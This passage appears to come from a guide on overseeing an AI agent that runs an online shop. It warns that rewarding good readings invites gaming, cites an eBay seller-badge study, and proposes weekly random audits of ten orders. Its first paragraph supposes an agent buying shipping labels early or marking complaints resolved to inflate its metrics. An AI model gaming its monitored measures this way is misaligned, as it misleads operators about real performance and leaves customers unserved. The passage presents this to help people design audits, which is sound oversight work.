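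All these controls can lose their value if the operator rewards the agent for good readings. *Designing Quality Certificates* found that when eBay based its seller badge more on its own administrative data and less on buyers' reports, sellers aimed their effort more precisely at the badge's threshold. An agent could similarly improve its readings by buying shipping labels early or marking complaints as resolved.

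A low-effort defence is to pick ten paid orders at random each week and trace them from listing to delivery or refund. In week 2 of the example, when only two orders had failed, this check would have had a 56% chance of finding at least one of them. By week 6, the chance of finding a failed order would have been 84%.
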